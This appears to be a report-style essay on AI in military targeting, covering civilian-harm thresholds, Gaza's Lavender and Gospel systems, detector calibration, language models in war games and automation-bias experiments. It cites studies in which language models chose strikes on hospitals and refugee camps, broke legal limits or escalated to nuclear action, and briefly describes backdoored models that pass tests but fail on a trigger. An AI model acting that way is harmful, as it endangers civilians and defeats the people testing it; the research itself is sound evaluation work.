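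The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that such a number forces commanders to discuss, before an operation begins, how much civilian harm they will accept. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process was rigorous and regularly updated. A fixed number can become a routine allowance that commanders use without asking whether a particular target justifies it.

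After the value was removed from doctrine, a theatre commander could still put a number in the orders for one operation. It is unclear from public evidence whether the 2024 edition restored the value or whether current orders use something similar. Either way, a force that delegates strikes needs some rule for referring the most dangerous ones to a higher commander, and a rule without a number is harder for a duty officer to apply.

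### When a wrong estimate picks the wrong commander

Take a force with these invented limits:

| Commander | Expected civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|
| Brigade | 0 |
| Division | Up to 5 |
| Theatre | More than 5 |

A brigade wants to strike the warehouse, and its software estimates four deaths in the flats next door. The brigade refers the strike to the division, whose commander judges it lawful and approves it. But the software has missed a family of four sheltering in a shed beside the warehouse. Including them would have raised the estimate to eight, so the decision should have gone to the theatre commander.

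The division commander followed the order correctly. The approval record would not reveal the mistake, because it would show an estimate of four and an approval from the right post for four. Because of the undercount, the commander weighs the strike on false information, and the more senior staff who might have noticed the family never review it. The same mistake in an estimate of one would not affect the routing, since the corrected estimate of five would still be within the division's limit.

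Overestimates also cause problems. If the software counts eight people in an empty building, the theatre commander has to review a strike that the brigade could have ordered. Repeated false alarms would slow the force down and encourage staff to look for ways around the limit.

One remedy is to refer strikes according to the upper end of a plausible range. If analysts think four people are probably in the flats but eight is realistic, the decision goes to the theatre commander. This takes time, and an analyst who always gives a wide range would send every decision upwards, so the force would have to check analysts' ranges against what investigators later found.

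Thresholds can also influence the estimate. A brigade that needs a quick answer has a reason to choose inputs that produce an estimate of zero. Sometimes the force wants this, for example when the brigade chooses a smaller bomb or waits until the residents have gone to work. It becomes a problem when staff switch to a more convenient population figure even though nothing on the ground has changed. A reviewer could look for this by comparing successive estimates for the same target and asking what changed.

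### Small strikes and large totals

Suppose the division approves 100 strikes in a month, each expected to kill three civilians, which is within the division's limit. The expected total is 300 deaths, but nobody above the division chose that total. A single strike expected to kill six civilians would have needed the theatre commander's approval.

AI makes this gap more important because it can increase the number of targets without changing the limit for each one. If the division finds and strikes ten times as many targets, with the same expected harm per target, the total rises to 3,000. A headquarters can also keep decisions at its own level by dividing one large operation into many small strikes.

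The obvious remedy is to add a cumulative limit. The division could approve strikes with up to five expected deaths each and 50 in total per week. Once the total passed 50, the theatre commander would review the campaign. In the example above, that would happen at the 17th strike.

Israel used a cumulative limit at the start of the war in Gaza in October 2023. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer, Shbair and colleagues, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reported an order that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described it as a precaution to limit the number of strikes, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the newspaper that officers might read it as a quota to fill. The military removed the limit two days later.

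Schmitt's concern is reasonable, but it is about how to write the order. A total that triggers a review is less likely to look like an allowance than one that commanders may use each day. The count should also include civilians found dead afterwards, since a running total of estimates alone would repeat any error in them.

### How estimates compare with outcomes

Armed forces rarely publish the estimate for a strike alongside the number of people it killed, so the method is hard for outsiders to test. The best-known independent check on the air war against Islamic State is *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), in the New York Times Magazine.

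Between April 2016 and June 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They interviewed witnesses, survivors and local officials, photographed bomb fragments and studied satellite images. For a systematic sample, they tried to identify every strike in three areas that Islamic State had held, and found 103. They gave the coordinates and likely dates to coalition analysts at the American air base in Qatar.

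About one in five of the coalition strikes the reporters identified had killed civilians. The coalition reported civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate the reporters found was more than 31 times the official one. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby.

A spokesman for Central Command said that American and coalition forces worked hard to be precise and described the campaign as among the most precise in military history. That claim does not explain the difference, because a bomb can hit its aimpoint exactly and still kill a family if the intelligence about the building is wrong.

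Khan and Gopal describe such a case. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two houses in Mosul and published a video of the bombing, describing it as a strike on a car-bomb facility. The houses belonged to Basim Razzo and his brother. The strike killed Razzo's wife and daughter, his brother and his nephew. The military later acknowledged its mistake.

The survey's three populated areas cannot represent every strike in Iraq, many of which hit open country, and witnesses may sometimes have been wrong about who dropped a bomb. But even if the true national rate were half of what the reporters found, it would still be more than 15 times the official figure. The survey shows that a force cannot test its advance estimates against its own casualty records if those records miss most of the deaths. It compared deaths on the ground with deaths the coalition had acknowledged, so it doesn't measure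 how far off each estimate was.

Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the American method of estimating harm. If the method overestimates harm in some situations, better figures would let commanders strike targets they now avoid. Recalibration could also correct any regular underestimates. Both corrections require people to investigate strikes and feed the results back to the analysts.

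The United States has recently cut the staff who might find errors in its estimates. According to Techdirt, former personnel say about 90% of the Pentagon's mission to reduce civilian harm has gone. Central Command cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled a handful of posts for the campaign against Iran. These claims come from people close to the programme, some of whom lost their jobs. If they are right, the military is less able to find such errors just as AI increases the number of strikes it can consider.

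### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public account of thresholds combined with AI-generated targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes Gospel as a system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to help commanders make rapid targeting decisions, and Lavender as one that looks for patterns in behaviour to help identify combatants. According to press accounts, Gospel mainly proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender marks people.

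Israel has publicly acknowledged Gospel. Its military said in 2023 that the system quickly produces recommendations, which a human analyst then compares with their own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new AI system had produced 100 in a day. Yuval Abraham's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the files on most potential targets, including homes, contained an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. If so, commanders often had this estimate when they approved a strike.

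The claims about Lavender come mainly from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, a later investigation for the same outlets. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had direct experience of AI-generated targets. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks, and that a separate program signalled when a marked man entered his family home.

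According to these officers, the military checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's outputs and found it about 90% accurate. It then authorised wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people on it as militants. The military did not strike everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of wrongful deaths. The errors still matter for the thresholds, because the estimate of civilian deaths would have left out a civilian wrongly marked as a militant, and the number of civilian deaths allowed for his supposed rank would still have applied to his family and neighbours.

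The reported limits depended on that rank:

| Target | Reported limit on expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Junior militant | 15 or 20 in the early weeks, as low as 5 at another point |
| Senior commander | More than 100 on several occasions |

These figures are far higher than those for earlier wars in Gaza. Kingsley and colleagues reported in the New York Times that in those wars Israeli officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely accepted ten or more. On 7 October 2023, after the Hamas attack, an order gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on targets that had not previously been a priority.

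A limit of 15 expected civilian deaths per strike, applied to 1,000 junior militants, would allow up to 15,000 expected civilian deaths without any single strike exceeding it. The limit is a maximum rather than a prediction, and many strikes would have had lower estimates.

Abraham's sources also described software that estimated how many people were in a house. It took the usual number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had left. If half had left, it would count five people in a house that usually held ten. The sources said that, for junior targets, the military often did not check the house itself.

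This method could predict the correct total for a neighbourhood but the wrong number for almost every house. Suppose there are 100 houses with ten residents each, and half the families leave, each as a whole household. The software predicts five people in every house. The total of 500 is correct, but 50 houses are empty and 50 still hold ten people. With a limit of seven, none of the houses would be referred to a higher commander, though the 50 occupied ones should be. Families who take in displaced relatives would make the error worse.

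The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own restrictions. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

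The two sides disagree partly about what to call the software, since both describe a tool that brings together information on suspected militants. The important dispute is whether analysts checked the people it listed. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions that it is hard to establish exactly what role such a system played in a particular strike without privileged access. Nobody outside the military has been able to test the 90% figure or learn how many strikes followed a 20-second review.

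The higher civilian limits have better support. The New York Times based its account on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, and reported a similar figure to Abraham's for ordinary strikes. The Israeli military told the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but that its forces had continued to follow the law. Commanders, not software, chose those limits, which would have allowed heavy civilian losses even if analysts had compiled the target list by hand. But the faster supply of targets gave officers more occasions to apply the limits.

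## What a machine's output is worth at each level of command

Israeli officers reportedly described Lavender as about 90% accurate. A figure like that can mean several things, and a commander who confuses them may trust a system far more than its results justify.

### Scores, calibration and error rates

A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be right, such as 0.9 beside the label "rocket launcher". Arthur Holland Michel explains in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, that the score reflects how closely something matches patterns in earlier data, which makes it an imperfect guide to the truth. He cites SKYNET, an American system that used location and phone records to look for members of al-Qaeda. It gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of membership than it gave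 many actual members.

A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a paper on object detectors, gives the example that about 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The match can be good for one type of object or region and poor for another, and an average will hide the difference. Suppose a detector identifies 100 vehicles, each with a score of 0.9, and 90 of the identifications are correct. It gets 78 of 80 right in open country but only 12 of 20 in town. The score is calibrated overall, but in town it should have been 0.6.

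A calibrated system can also be useless. If 2% of the vehicles in a district are rocket launchers, a system that gives every vehicle a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects that a system flags as targets. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged objects that are harmless, which can be much higher because harmless objects usually far outnumber targets. A commander about to strike a flagged object needs to know the system's precision, which is the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

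### Why half the flags can be wrong

A hypothetical district contains 10,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets. A detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. Staff then run a second check, which passes 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real targets | Other objects | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the district | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
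| After the detector | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| After an independent second check | 162 | about 20 | 89% |
| After a check that repeats the detector's errors | 180 | 196 | 48% |

The detector classifies 9,784 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate. But a system that never flagged anything would classify 9,800 correctly.

The result depends heavily on how common targets are. If the district held 2,000 targets, 92% of the same detector's flags would mark real targets, but if it held 20, only 8% would. A brigade that has learned to trust a detector on a front line full of enemy vehicles could therefore be badly wrong to trust it in the town behind the line, where targets are rarer.

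Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers:

**Odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)**

The odds before the flag are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The detector's flag multiplies them by 45 (0.9 ÷ 0.02), which gives 45 to 49, or a probability of 48%. The second check multiplies them by another 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), which gives 405 to 49, or 89%.

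The second multiplication is valid only if the check's errors are independent of the detector's. An analyst who looks at the same blurred image, already knowing the score, may accept every false flag. In practice, many checks are partly independent. If half of the 196 false flags are decoys that fool both the detector and the analyst, about 108 false flags pass the check, and only 60% of the flags that pass are real. A radio intercept or a drone pass with a different sensor is a better check, because a tarpaulin that confuses a camera doesn't affect a radio receiver.

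Even a good check has a price. In the example it discards 18 real targets, on top of the 20 that the detector missed.

### From the analyst's screen to the commander's list

Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.9 to a vehicle near the warehouse. The analyst sees in the image that a tarpaulin covers half of the vehicle. The targeting officer receives a file with the label "rocket launcher", a position, a time and perhaps the score. The commander sees one line on a list, with a priority and an estimate of civilian harm. Neither the file nor the list mentions the tarpaulin, even though nobody has lied.

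The loss of information often begins with a cut-off. If the software labels every vehicle scoring above 0.7 as a rocket launcher, anyone who receives only the label cannot tell a score of 0.71 from one of 0.99. Ranking removes more. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender as combining phone calls, messaging records, social connections and changes of address into a risk score, then ranking people by it. A person's rank does not show whether the probability is 95% or 40%, and someone will be at the top even if every probability on the list is low.

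The file also contains more claims than the detector's output. Suppose the staff are 90% sure that the vehicle is a launcher, 80% sure that it has not moved, and 90% sure that the coordinates are right. If those doubts are independent, the chance that all three claims are true is 65%. A file that gives only the detector's 0.9 greatly overstates that chance. Holland Michel points out that no single measure covers every kind of uncertainty, and that there are generally no accepted standards for conveying even one kind to the user. A force would therefore have to write its own standards.

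Software that performs several steps makes this harder to notice. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which one system produces a ranked target list with confidence levels, sources and damage estimates, and proposes ways to strike. When the target prepares to move, the system offers a weapon with a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate. The commander and the legal officer weigh the risk of escape against the added danger to civilians. The same system supplies both sides of that comparison, and neither side tests whether the system identified the target correctly.

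A headquarters can also count one source twice if reports of it arrive from two echelons. A brigade's drone films a vehicle, the detector flags it, and the brigade reports it to the division and enters it in a shared database. An intelligence cell at theatre headquarters finds the entry and sends the division its own report of a launcher in the area. The division now has two reports based on one video. If its staff treat them as independent detections, they will multiply the odds by 45 twice and arrive at 98%, when the correct figure is still 48%. To prevent this, each report should name the original sensor and the time of collection, and any later summary should keep both details.

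A correct detection can still mislead. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 attack in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

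The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat, which the detection alone could not justify. Shabibi's account does not establish what else the commander knew, so it cannot show how much the commander relied on the detection.

### How sure is sure enough

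The certainty a commander needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the benefit of a correct strike and C the cost of a wrong one. The expected gain from striking is p × B, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger only if:

**p > C ÷ (B + C)**

If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability that a flag is correct must be at least 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, to justify a strike. The flags that passed the independent check, at 89%, fall just short. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, which might suit a case where a mistake would only waste a shell on a decoy. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, as it might be beside a school, the threshold is 95%.

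This lets a force base the level of trust it requires on the consequences, just as lethality thresholds determine the rank of the person who decides. Higher headquarters should choose the ratios before operations begin, because a brigade that wants to fire has a reason to exaggerate B. The calculation fails if p comes from an uncalibrated score.

The formula compares striking with doing nothing, but there is often a third choice: looking again. If a drone can check the launcher in five minutes and the launcher is not about to fire, another look is probably better than a strike at 91%. If the launcher is about to fire on a barracks, people could die because of the delay, and B should include their lives.

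However, the rule cannot replace the legal test. If B were nine times C, the bar would fall to 10%, and the formula would approve a strike on something with a 90% chance of being civilian. Under the law of war, the value a target would have if it were military does not justify attacking something that is probably civilian. Certainty about identity is not enough either. As Holland Michel notes, a system may correctly detect an enemy soldier whom it would be illegal to kill because he is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through wounds or surrender.

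The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never substitute for a person's judgement on whether someone or something is a lawful target. It also considers relying on one system's output alone unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information. A force can use the formula to require more certainty than the law does, but never less.

### Why laboratory accuracy fails in the field

Holland Michel cites a 2021 Defense One article about a US Air Force targeting AI whose success rate was supposedly 90% but actually about 25%. He uses it to show that even subtle differences in how people collect data can cause errors. The underlying problem remains. According to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), models often become dangerously overconfident when images differ from those used in training.

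Research on self-driving cars offers some evidence of how detectors fail in new surroundings. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one collection of road images and tested it on another. At their chosen cut-off, most of its errors were missed objects. In a separate experiment on foggy streets, Kuzucu and colleagues improved calibration by correcting the detector's confidence scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Reliable scores for the objects a detector finds therefore don't guarantee that it has found most of the objects present.

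Missed objects matter on battlefields as well as on roads, though the settings differ. If a detector misses a launcher, the enemy keeps it. If staff use a detector to look for civilians around a target, a miss lowers the collateral damage estimate and may send the decision to a commander who is too junior. A screen that shows no civilians is weak evidence that none are there, particularly if the sensor cannot see through roofs.

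Armed forces also have little suitable training data. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, note that combat data are scarce, and that enemy deception and gaps in sensor coverage skew what exists. Wood and colleagues give the example of a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 image frames, or between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary video speeds. They accept that the developers probably chose the frames with care, and the range of weather, terrain and vehicles in them matters more than the running time.

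An enemy, unlike fog, adapts to the detector. Soldiers can hide a launcher under branches, build a wooden copy or broadcast false radio signals. A copy with a radio transmitter inside could produce both a false detection by the image model and a false intercept, even though the intercept was supposed to be an independent check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that an adversary might also corrupt the training data or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails on a particular trigger. They say that researchers have observed such failures in experiments, but those experiments don't establish how likely the failures are in war.

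Training data also become outdated as the enemy changes its vehicles and habits, so commanders need recent results from the area where they are fighting. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* explains that scores are difficult to correct in a new setting without labelled local examples. Someone therefore has to find out what a sample of the objects really were.

The sample has to include objects that the detector did not flag. In the worked example, 20 real targets are among the 9,624 unflagged objects, so staff would check about 480 objects for every missed target they found. A force that investigates only its strikes will never find these misses. It will also overestimate the detector's accuracy, because staff will have rejected the weakest flags before any strike.

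### Language models

A recommended course of action is harder to score than a detection, since there may be no single right answer to compare it with. A language model can write that it is "90% confident", but the figure means little unless someone has checked how often such statements are true. Probasco and colleagues warn that these models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it.

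*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports the most detailed public experiment on which targets language models choose. One model played all six fictional countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen were diplomatic, cyber or other moves short of a strike, and the other 15 were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Another model summarised the consequences before the next turn.

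Drinkall tested three models in 90 simulations. For each model, ten were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Civilian-target strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | About one-third | 16.83 |
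| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

The civilian targets included hospitals, refugee camps and religious gatherings. Six countries each took three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices in all, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. But a staff that consults a model hundreds of times will probably receive such a recommendation.

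Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 showed a statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ reliably in their use of dual-use strikes, and region made little difference to civilian strikes.

Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a fixed casualty value, averaged from three real attacks. The values ran from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average value of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This suggests that a short test might miss the worst behaviour of a system that staff will use throughout a crisis.

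These numbers do not predict how a military system would behave. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu with so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and the experiment had no human group for comparison. The models tested are also well behind current ones, and none had been adapted for military use. The experiment is better evidence that models differ than that any current model is dangerous, so a force should test the exact model it plans to use.

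*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. The leading commercial models generally respected the law, but small models designed for portable hardware broke it in nearly 70% of the situations that tested a legal limit. The researchers built those situations around dilemmas such as human shields, so the figure does not show how often the models would break the law in everyday use. Performance fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models or removed information. Asking models to set out their reasoning first reduced violations.

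A theatre headquarters can run a large model in a data centre, while a company out of radio contact may have only a small, compressed one. The unit with the fewest people to check a model's output could therefore have the least reliable model. When delegating authority, a commander should not assume that the two models are equally good just because their screens look alike.

A model's answers can also change for trivial reasons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. Staff can test a recommendation by asking the same question several times in different words. Conflicting answers show that the recommendation is fragile, but matching answers add little support because they all come from one model using the same data.

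A few runs may also miss rare but serious failures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises simulations in which Rivera and colleagues tested five models. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 later models, though those are no longer recent either.

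### What each echelon needs to know

An analyst needs enough detail to challenge a single output, while a theatre commander needs to know how the system performs across the whole force.

| Post | What should accompany the output |
|---|---|
| Analyst | The original image and its time, the score, other plausible labels, and the detector's recent record on this type of object and terrain |
| Targeting officer | The origin of every report, which checks were independent, the analyst's doubts in words, and when someone last confirmed the position |
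| Commander deciding on the strike | A probability range for the whole claim, the required bar, the weakest piece of evidence, and what another look would cost |
| Theatre commander | The share of sampled flags that were real, by area and week, the estimated number of missed targets, and any change to a model or cut-off |

The line shown to the commander can be short. In a few seconds, a commander can read "Rocket launcher, 60 to 75%, one video source, last seen 40 minutes ago, 90% required", see that the strike is not ready, and identify something to ask the staff to improve.

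Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set when, where and in what context units may use a system, and that units regularly certify its use. Commanders should adjust those limits to match field results. If a detector's precision falls from 90% to 60% in one district after the enemy introduces decoys, the theatre commander can require a second sensor there and keep using the detector as before elsewhere.

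The number of outputs matters too. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also describes an artillery targeter who found himself repeatedly clicking "accept" with little information about why the machine had flagged each target, a possible sign of automation bias. The precision of Maven's output is not public. At the 89% precision in the worked example, 1,000 targets would include about 110 mistakes and 5,000 would include about 540. A theatre commander who wanted no more mistakes than before would have to raise precision to about 98% or hold back the outputs that staff had no time to check.

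## How people review machine recommendations

Automation bias leads people to accept bad recommendations from a machine. In a less visible form, it leads them to overlook something because the machine raised no alarm, as when a drone crew ignores a launcher on its screen because the software has not drawn a box around it. The opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, even when the evidence favours the machine.

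The main concern in writing on military AI has been automation bias. Experiments with soldiers and cadets have had more mixed results. In one of the two best-known accidents, people seem to have trusted the machine too much, and in the other, too little.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described this source as either extensively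 tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they changed their answers depended on how much they knew about AI. With other characteristics held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

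The curve is fairly shallow. A changed answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5, so most had good reason to take advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

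*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were compared with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture.

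| | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% of rounds | 3.9% of rounds |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right | 45.1% of rounds | 44.4% of rounds |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, and that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The first conclusion is better supported. Judging by its number of rounds, the comparison seems to include every easy round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. If the advice was wrong in half of those rounds, cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice and the public about 18%. These rates are close to those from the researchers' regression, which also adjusted for practice scores.

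The same counting method probably exaggerates distrust. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then saw the AI agree had no reason to change the answer, but would still count as having rejected good advice. Cadets kept their answer in 229 rounds in which the AI was right. If they were as accurate in those rounds as in practice, they would have already agreed with the AI in about 200 of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

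Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the source was a human or an AI. This result is encouraging whichever way the rounds are counted, because reviewers should respond to evidence of reliability. But the experiment can't show whether West Point taught the cadets to do so or admitted people who already would. It also did not test whether they would miss something when the AI gave no warning.

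### Soldiers deciding whether to fire

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to a real decision than a survey about identifying an aircraft, a task that kills no one even in the story participants read. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI system for recommending targets. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

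Shereshevsky says the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. These soldiers trusted the software less than they trusted people, but they might still miss its mistakes, since a reviewer can be slightly more suspicious of a machine and still approve most of its errors. Extra detail may have helped participants judge each case, or it may have made the software seem more credible whether or not it was right.

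A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the soldiers had behaved differently because researchers were watching. The commenter contrasted the result with reports that Israeli officers had approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an experiment on individual soldiers would not detect a standard that was too low, because the soldiers would only be applying the one their commanders had set.

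A smaller Australian experiment found that AI had no detectable effect in either direction. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainee officers control of a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with only a phone or camera. The rules allowed them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. The trainees seemed to rely on what they saw and give the labels little weight. But with 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

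In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone warfare in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians using unclear evidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The task was not intended to copy a real military procedure.

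These results are easier to reconcile if people rely on a machine most when they cannot check its answer themselves. The Australian trainees could see whether the stranger was holding a gun, while Holbrook's participants were uncertain what they had seen. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This raises concern about higher headquarters, where a commander may see only a ranked list.

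### What officers say they trust

Surveys of senior officers measure attitudes rather than decisions, but those officers will help choose which systems the force adopts. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) describes Paul Lushenko's October 2023 survey of students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate likely future generals and admirals. Officers read about an AI system that supported either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five. A baseline group read a description that didn't specify the type of decision or oversight.

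Officers' trust fell most, by 18.8% from the baseline, when the system made strategic decisions under machine oversight. With human oversight of strategic decisions, it fell by 10.5%. Officers' support for adopting battlefield systems under machine oversight was about 6.5% above the baseline, without a corresponding rise in trust. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept such systems because the armed forces expect speed to be an advantage in future wars. A reviewer who distrusts a tool but believes the force needs it may still approve its output.

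The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a related experiment that varied nine features of an AI system. The results in Lushenko (2026), *AI, trust, and the war room*, indicate that officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose and remained under some human control. International oversight also increased trust, as did better prospects for protecting civilians and soldiers and completing the mission. The samples do not represent the whole US military. The preference for human control is reasonable, but if officers trust a system more because a person approves its output, a hurried approval could increase their trust without making the output more reliable.

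### When the screen offers one option

The design of the screen can affect how responsible a reviewer feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 online participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten videos in which the drone had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software let them select six, four, two or one of the actions and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the final video, every available action led to a crash.

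Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also decided faster, and they made fewer mistakes because the software had kept the right action available in the first nine videos. Having six options instead of two made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or how responsible participants felt.

A targeting screen that shows one recommended strike above an "approve" button resembles what the one-option group saw. The comparison is imperfect because rejecting a strike may be the best decision, whereas rejecting every action could not save the drone, and participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. A screen that gave "reject" and "look again" the same prominence as "approve" would make the option to reject easier to see. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, such as one good option beside an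 obviously bad one, because they leave the person with no real decision.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame a mix of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that usually relied on the automatic settings.
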